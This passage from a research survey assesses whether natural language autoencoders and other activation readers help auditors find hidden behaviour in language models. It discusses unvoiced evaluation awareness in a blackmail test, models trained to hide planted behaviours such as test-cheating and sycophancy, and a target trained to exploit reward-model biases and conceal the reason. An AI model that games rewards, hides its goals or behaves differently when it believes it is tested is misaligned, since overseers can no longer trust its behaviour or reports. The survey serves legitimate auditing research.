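This is better evidence than any of the accuracy tests that NLAs read activations. However, the secret word isn't necessarily privileged information, because the models' hints can give it away. The fine-tuning may also have left an unusually strong trace, as it did in the first secret-keeping models. The control shows that an NLA can pick up a concept that training made prominent in the activations, but it doesn't show that an NLA can report a belief the model formed about a particular conversation.

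### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation, because a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The argument is conceptual, and the paper includes no experiments or baselines.

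Several experiments support the distinction. In Denamganaï's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it was much easier to match a description to its conversation than to tell a true account from a similar false one. On the first task, the gap closed by 58% to 74%, depending on the method. Karvonen and colleagues examined prompt edits that changed a model's behaviour. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims.

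Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA's descriptions reveal what caused a model's error. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to work this out from the NLA's description of the last square. The judge's score stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and later changes to the NLA didn't help either.

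They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. That may be true of Qwen3-8B. But in Denamganaï's hint test, the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, even though a linear probe found its influence. Bazzani and Mossing didn't report a text-only score for their hint test.

They also didn't report one for their test of fabrication, in which a broken tool made a clerical task impossible and Qwen invented the missing result. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as false. But anyone who saw the tool fail and Qwen give a result anyway would suspect the same. The scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

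Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some causal evidence on the other side. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended with a rhyme that fitted the edit. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers made the model choose odd ones more often. The text of a description is therefore connected in some way to what the model does next. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the model might respond the same way to a representation of the instructions, which need not be a belief.

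### Suspicion that the transcript doesn't mention

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after it reads that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If the model did recognise the test, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation.

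To measure this on many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript. Another model grades each description, and they flag the transcript if any description refers to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Because one description is enough, many transcripts can be flagged even if few descriptions mention a test. If the descriptions were independent, flagging 26% of transcripts would require only 0.6% of descriptions to mention a test.

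The researchers can't compare the flags with what the model believed. They therefore changed conditions in three ways that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary conversations and coding sessions. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the NLA flagged two.
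- **Steering.** They took the difference between the activations for a prompt that announces a test and those for a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding this vector to the model's activations raised the rate of flags on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realistic wording.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate of flags fell or stayed the same on each, though several of the differences could be noise.

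Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA flagged suspicion of being tested in 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, where the model never mentioned a test. It flagged this in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

A text-only model would probably also distinguish the evaluations from the ordinary conversations. Some of the descriptions counted as suspicion only name the benchmark, for example by calling a problem a "GPQA-style question". GPQA is a public set of science questions, and a model familiar with it could recognise one from its wording. The describing model started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could recover the type of question from the activation and add the name from its own knowledge. Both flagged Claude Code sessions were conversations about designing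 evaluations, so the NLA had apparently detected the topic and the grader had counted it as suspicion.

Realistic wording has the same weakness, because it changes the text as well as what the model might believe. Šekrst and Geld make this objection to all three manipulations. The rate of flags would change in the same direction if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark.

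Steering is the best of the three because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. A reader that saw only the prompt would give the same answer each time, although one that also saw the response might notice a difference. Adding the vector is weak evidence about ordinary transcripts, since it puts the idea of a test into the activations that the NLA then reads. Subtracting it is more informative, because the drop in flags suggests that the original readings depended on something test-related in the activations. But that could be recognition of the format rather than a belief about the situation.

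The blackmail test gives a rare chance to check the NLA's descriptions against what the model wrote, because the model sometimes voiced its suspicion there. Fewer transcripts showed suspicion in the descriptions than in the model's own words. The NLA described only 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand, so it often missed the relevant passage, but descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it either. If the NLA's descriptions don't mention suspicion, that is therefore poor evidence that the model had none.

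The other obvious baseline is to ask the model afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss this but don't report trying it. They object that a follow-up question lets the model put together clues it hadn't connected while answering, and that a deceptive model might lie. They think the NLA is less likely to draw new conclusions, because each description is based on a single activation. This seems plausible, although they acknowledge that the describing model could in principle infer more than the activation contains.

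Asking a model brings out some suspicion that it doesn't voice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, but identified 45.5% of the evaluations when asked after an interaction. For its predecessor, Opus 4.5, the figures were 11.0% and 12.5%. These figures come from different transcripts, so they can't show whether an NLA would find more than a question does.

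Even with the same transcripts, comparing rates wouldn't be enough. Suppose a text-only model flagged 60% of the coding problems and the NLA flagged 26%. Both figures could be correct, since 60% of the problems might look like tests while Opus noticed in only 26% of cases. Deciding between the two methods requires knowing, for each transcript, whether Opus recognised the test.

### A model that marks its suspicions

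Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply this information. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to print the sign in its final answer without discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. With a system prompt identifying it as one of these models, the model printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and on 14.8% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

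The sign is a good but imperfect label for suspicion. When the system prompt stated that the model was not in an evaluation, it printed the sign on fewer than 1% of prompts in every dataset, so it wasn't merely responding to the format of the questions. Without such a statement, though, it responded mostly to exam-like questions. It printed the sign on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the original Qwen was more likely to suspect a test.

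The researchers built several readers on the original Qwen, so none of them could have learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC for predicting the sign from the activations just before the model starts to reason. The Jacobian Lens is similar to the logit lens, but it replaces the remaining layers with an average linear approximation. The last column gives the AUC for the original Qwen reading the same activations without the oracle's training.

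| Prompts | Best linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle | Untrained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| **Median** | **0.66** | **0.72** | **0.63** | **0.36** |

No method works reliably on all four sets. The activation oracle has a large lead over the untrained reader, but its training may have taught it which way to answer rather than how to find more information. The untrained reader's median AUC is below 0.5, which means it tends to rank cases in the wrong order. Reversing its answers would give a median of 0.64, about the same as the oracle's. The training was still useful, because an auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse the answers. The researchers also let the untrained reader use whichever of the 18 question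 formats and layers worked best for it, and its median rose to 0.58.

Prompts in BBH, a set of reasoning problems, begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any score in the BBH row. With guessing as the weak baseline and the first word as the strong one, the best probe's surviving share is −35%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because someone has to see labelled examples to learn which word goes with the sign. Donnelly and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline for the other three sets, where the wording may predict the sign less well.

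They didn't test an NLA either. Someone could train one on the original Qwen3.5-27B, apply it to this model, and compare its flags with those of a strong text-only model that reads the same prompts and reasoning. A stricter test would change the weights but keep the text the same. For example, researchers could train one copy to regard multiple-choice questions as tests and another to regard them as homework, then give both the same questions. A text-only reader couldn't tell the copies apart before they answered, but an NLA that could read the target's suspicion would describe them differently.

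## Auditing agents with and without access to internals

Someone who audits a real model has no fixed list of questions and no answer key. Auditing games imitate this situation. Researchers plant a trait in a model, and an auditor who doesn't know the trait investigates the model and reports a conclusion. Human auditors can play each game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, replaced them with AI agents, which are language models that choose and use tools over many steps. An agent can start the same investigation afresh any number of times, so researchers can measure what a tool contributes:

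uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

This is an addition test, because the agent can talk to the target in both conditions. It also demands more of the auditor than the tests on secret words, where the auditor only had to pick one token from a list. An agent has to decide when to use a tool and what to do with the output. Even an accurate reader of activations may provide no uplift, because the agent may ignore it, misunderstand it or find the trait without it. The uplift can even be negative if the output misleads the agent.

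### The AuditBench models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four copies for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it.

- **Planting with transcripts.** The target trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
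- **Planting with documents.** The target trains on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. During the audit, a system prompt tells every target that it is PRISM-4.
- **Hiding with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Another model tries to extract confessions with adversarial prompts and prefilled openings. The researchers have the confessions rewritten by a language model, and the target learns to imitate the rewritten replies.
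- **Hiding with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO).** The target learns from the rewritten replies as good examples and from the confessions as bad ones. This reduced confessions more than SFT did.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target and has at most one additional tool in each run. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the behaviour. With ten guesses, it could succeed by luck, since almost anyone would include flattery. Testing an agent that guesses without contacting the target would show how much luck contributes to the scores. Luck affects the uplift from a tool less, because the agent without the tool also gets ten guesses.

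The table shows the percentage of successful runs for each tool across all 56 targets, with 16 runs per target. Text completion has the target continue raw text without the chat template. The Petri tool gives the agent summaries of earlier conversations between the target and Petri, an automated auditing program.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5 to 35.0 |
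| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3 |

The three scaffolded tools did best. In each, a separate model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, the target responds to them, and the agent reads all the responses. The agent could have written such prompts itself, but it seldom did. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the start of the target's response, it often chose an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

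### How the training changes the comparison

The rates differ greatly between the training conditions, which the overall rates don't show. The five white-box tools were activation oracles, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering.

| Planted with | Hidden with | Average of the white-box tools against chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
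| Transcripts | SFT | Less than a point apart, at about 34% | Modest gain |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

Text completion's advantage comes almost entirely from the targets trained on documents. Its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the targets trained on transcripts. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when it continues raw text. The training against confessions probably did little to prevent this, because it covered prompts and prefilled openings in a chat.

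The white-box average also mixes very different tools. On the document targets hidden with SFT, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report little benefit from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders on any type of target. That leaves roughly 60% for activation oracles and for the other kind of steering, which imitates the effect of a prefilled opening. With chat alone as the weak baseline and scaffolded text completion as the strong one, a tool at 60% would have an uplift of 20 points but a surviving share of about −130%. The share for the white-box average is about −590%, mainly because its initial lead over chat alone is so small.

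The comparison put the activation oracle at a disadvantage. The tool took no input from the agent. It asked the oracle the same question at every token of 50 prompts from a fixed list and returned the answers. The agent couldn't ask about a suspicious reply, even though the main attraction of an oracle is that it can answer open-ended questions. The scaffolded tools did accept hints from the agent about what to try. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the SFT targets and none of the KTO targets, which may partly explain why the white-box tools did worse on the KTO targets. No agent had both a white-box tool and a scaffolded one, so the results can't show whether an oracle would help an agent that already used black-box methods well.

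One of the document targets, which is sceptical of AI regulation, shows how much the tools can add. With chat alone, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the oracle and 15 with scaffolded text completion. So the oracle helped a lot on this target, but an auditor could do equally well without access to the activations.

Another target gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. Scaffolded user persona sampling did. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 of 16 on the transcript version, both of which used SFT to hide the behaviour. The white-box tools had analysed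 generic prompts, which may not have triggered it.

Sometimes the tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another problem was that honesty steering often made targets confess to misbehaviour they didn't have. The auditing agent was Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might handle both problems better, which could change the tools' scores.

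Models trained on transcripts remain difficult to audit, even for methods that use the weights. *WaXup* (2026) uses models with known behaviours to train an introspector to state what fine-tuning has taught a model. Its changes to the introspector's training raised the success rate by 7.3 points on the Qwen3-14B targets that were trained on transcripts and trained with KTO to hide their behaviours. This is a relative gain of 44%, which implies a final rate of only about 24%.

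### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training partly because earlier work had shown that some model organisms are unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a fine-tuned model and through the original. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

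δ(j) = average over texts of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a difference that remains after averaging is a constant trace of the fine-tuning. In a method they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), the researchers translated this trace into tokens with Patchscopes and the logit lens. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the trace to its activations while it answered ordinary prompts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscopes gave "Culinary", and the steered model began to write baking manuals. Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscopes tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training.

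They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included models trained on bad advice, models hiding a word and a model that had acquired a preference for cats. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original. A grader scored the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher scores required details.

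| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Text inversion can't explain this lead, because the web texts contain no information about the fine-tuning. But the black-box baseline is weaker than 50 prompts might suggest, because the agent had to write the prompts itself. Most of the organisms had also been trained on documents, the condition in which scaffolded text completion later did well on AuditBench. ADL also includes steered replies, so the scores don't separate what the agent learned from reading activations from what it learned from changing them.

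Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by always making baking-related words slightly more likely. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the trace with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned model then predicted its training texts less well. On ordinary text, two of the three models tested improved, as expected if the trace hurts predictions outside the training subject.

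Adding ordinary text to the training data removed most of the trace. The researchers kept the 40,000 fine-tuning texts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts substantially weakened the trace, and with equal numbers no agent scored above 2 on average. The extra data also made some models learn the false facts less well, which may explain part of the fall in detection. This effect was worst for Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace disappeared at the lowest ratio of ordinary to fine-tuning texts.

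The ADL agent's large lead therefore depends on a feature of the training that commercial models may lack. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left little or no readable trace. But traces of narrow training can survive alongside broad changes. When they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the version from before any chat training, the agent still did about as well.

### Oracles and autoencoders on activation differences

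Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles in the same setup, on organisms with a weaker trace. They trained six models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half the data. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations and a general request to describe what was happening in the text. It had never trained on such differences. The auditing agent used the oracle's answers to form a hypothesis about the fine-tuning.

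Agents with the oracle and agents with ADL both averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly above the black-box agents. A 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance. Higher grades required it to notice that the model was misaligned, but only one of the six models showed misalignment beyond its training subject. A better method of reading activations may therefore have had little opportunity to score higher. The oracle had a practical advantage over ADL, which needed about 100 trial generations to tune the steering strength.

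Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to activation differences in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The NLAs recovered the secret word for most of the word-game models, although they had been trained only on single activations from the original models. They were better than a black-box baseline at identifying what models trained on bad advice had learned, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

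The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes. This fits Minder and colleagues' account of a constant trace left by fine-tuning. An auditor can therefore learn about the fine-tuning before the model generates anything, but a reading from these positions can't reveal how the model processes a particular conversation.

### Finding a hidden objective without its training data

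NLAs have also given agents a clear advantage in a game where ordinary questioning nearly always failed. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to seek high scores from reward models, which score a language model's replies during training as a substitute for human ratings. Anthropic first trained the target on documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason. An auditor wins only by showing that the target knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, so finding the odd recipes isn't enough.

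In the earlier experiments by Bricken and colleagues, a single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were important to this success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the sparse autoencoder helped when it was trained on the target's own data, including the documents about the study, but not when those documents were left out. It may therefore have served mainly as another way to search the training data.

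Anthropic repeated the game with an NLA and a sparse autoencoder trained only on generic data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time and those without it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations that called this a known bias of reward models.

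When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the study, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. When they could also search the data from later training, they did worse because they mostly searched that data, and the NLA helped again. Part of the NLA's benefit therefore depends on where the agent fails to look, a problem similar to the elicitation confounder.

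The choice of layer may have made the NLA look more useful than it would be in a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't know the hidden objective couldn't choose the layer this way.

The describing model also started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained information about the invented study. A natural control would give it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipes. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, that information would have come from its own weights. Its descriptions could still help an auditor, since the target's weights contain the same information. But the auditor might then get that information without reading any activations, by training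 a copy of the target to answer questions about itself openly.

The grading may also favour agents with access to internals. The researchers found that the original grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to credit it. An agent can now win by quoting NLA descriptions in which the target's behaviour appears as a reward-model bias. This is reasonable if the descriptions are accurate, but the game doesn't test their accuracy separately.

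The most important missing comparison is with a stronger black-box agent, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report a score. The target was trained on synthetic documents, and on AuditBench, scaffolded text completion exposed most behaviours planted that way. If a stronger black-box agent also won less than 3% of the time, the case for the NLA would be much stronger. The result shows that an NLA can help an agent connect odd behaviour with its cause, though the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found.

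### Biases that models state in their reasoning

A black-box agent's success also depends on what the target reveals in its explanations. Wang and colleagues examined this with models trained to make biased medical decisions. The biases were towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. The training data contained only answers to multiple-choice questions, so the models had not been taught what to say about the bias when the researchers later asked them to think step by step.

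The audits covered 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each of which had learned one of the biases. The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, began with ten biased answers from the target and had 15 turns to investigate. It could use two turns to see the output of a white-box tool. Another model graded the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The black-box auditor did better on targets that stated their bias more often in their reasoning, with a strong correlation of 0.79. But the 163 models have only three biases between them, and auditors found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily, so differences between the biases could account for much of the correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for each bias would show whether models that state their bias more often are easier to audit than others with the same bias.

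Whether white-box tools helped depended on the bias. Honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian Lens all helped with the race bias, but steering lowered the average grade on the age bias by 0.21 points. Since the auditor also had the target's replies, the extra output must have misled it or taken up turns it could have better used.

These models had almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues found. Even without ordinary chat data in the mix, at most about 1% of the tokens from the activation differences were relevant to the bias. Adding chat data made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from that of the original Llama in all six comparisons, so Wang and colleagues recommend against adding it routinely. They prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which kept the bias at nearly full strength and restored much of the model's medical accuracy.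 Researchers should therefore check that a model organism has these traces before mixing in unrelated data to remove them.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues studied models without planted traits. They sampled 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a language model look for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 replies.

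These experiments supplied the claims for the prediction test, in which activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders gave no advantage over the transcript alone. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The tools still gave no advantage after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each one, and they also didn't help with a target that writes out its reasoning.

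Karvonen and colleagues think planted traits are easier to read because they appear in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt. If gold shows up in the activations at the start of a reply to a greeting, an auditor can notice that it doesn't belong there. With the random-number function, the cause of the error is already in the prompt. The auditor has to learn that the parameter names produced the error, and a description that mentions both doesn't establish this.

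The test favours a reader of the text because it includes only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can change. It leaves out causes that no such edit would expose, such as a few faulty training examples. The researchers also barred the tools from changing the prompt or the activations, because that would mean running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader could do under these rules. The result still seriously weakens the claim that success on planted traits carries over to ordinary behaviour.

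The researchers also tested whether the target models had privileged information about themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so access to its own internal states gave a model no measurable advantage over another model with the same training.

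Defenders of activation readers often say these tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which an auditor can then check by other means. Bazzani and Mossing describe an example from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, when NLAs pointed to cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Karvonen and colleagues compared this use of NLAs with guessing. They took four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, including the one in which Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, and described each behaviour to Claude Opus without its cause. Opus could guess every cause that the NLA had suggested. This test favours guessing, because people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and a correct guess may be one of several. An NLA would still save an auditor time if it singled out the right one. An experiment could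 measure this by counting how many hypotheses each auditor has to check.
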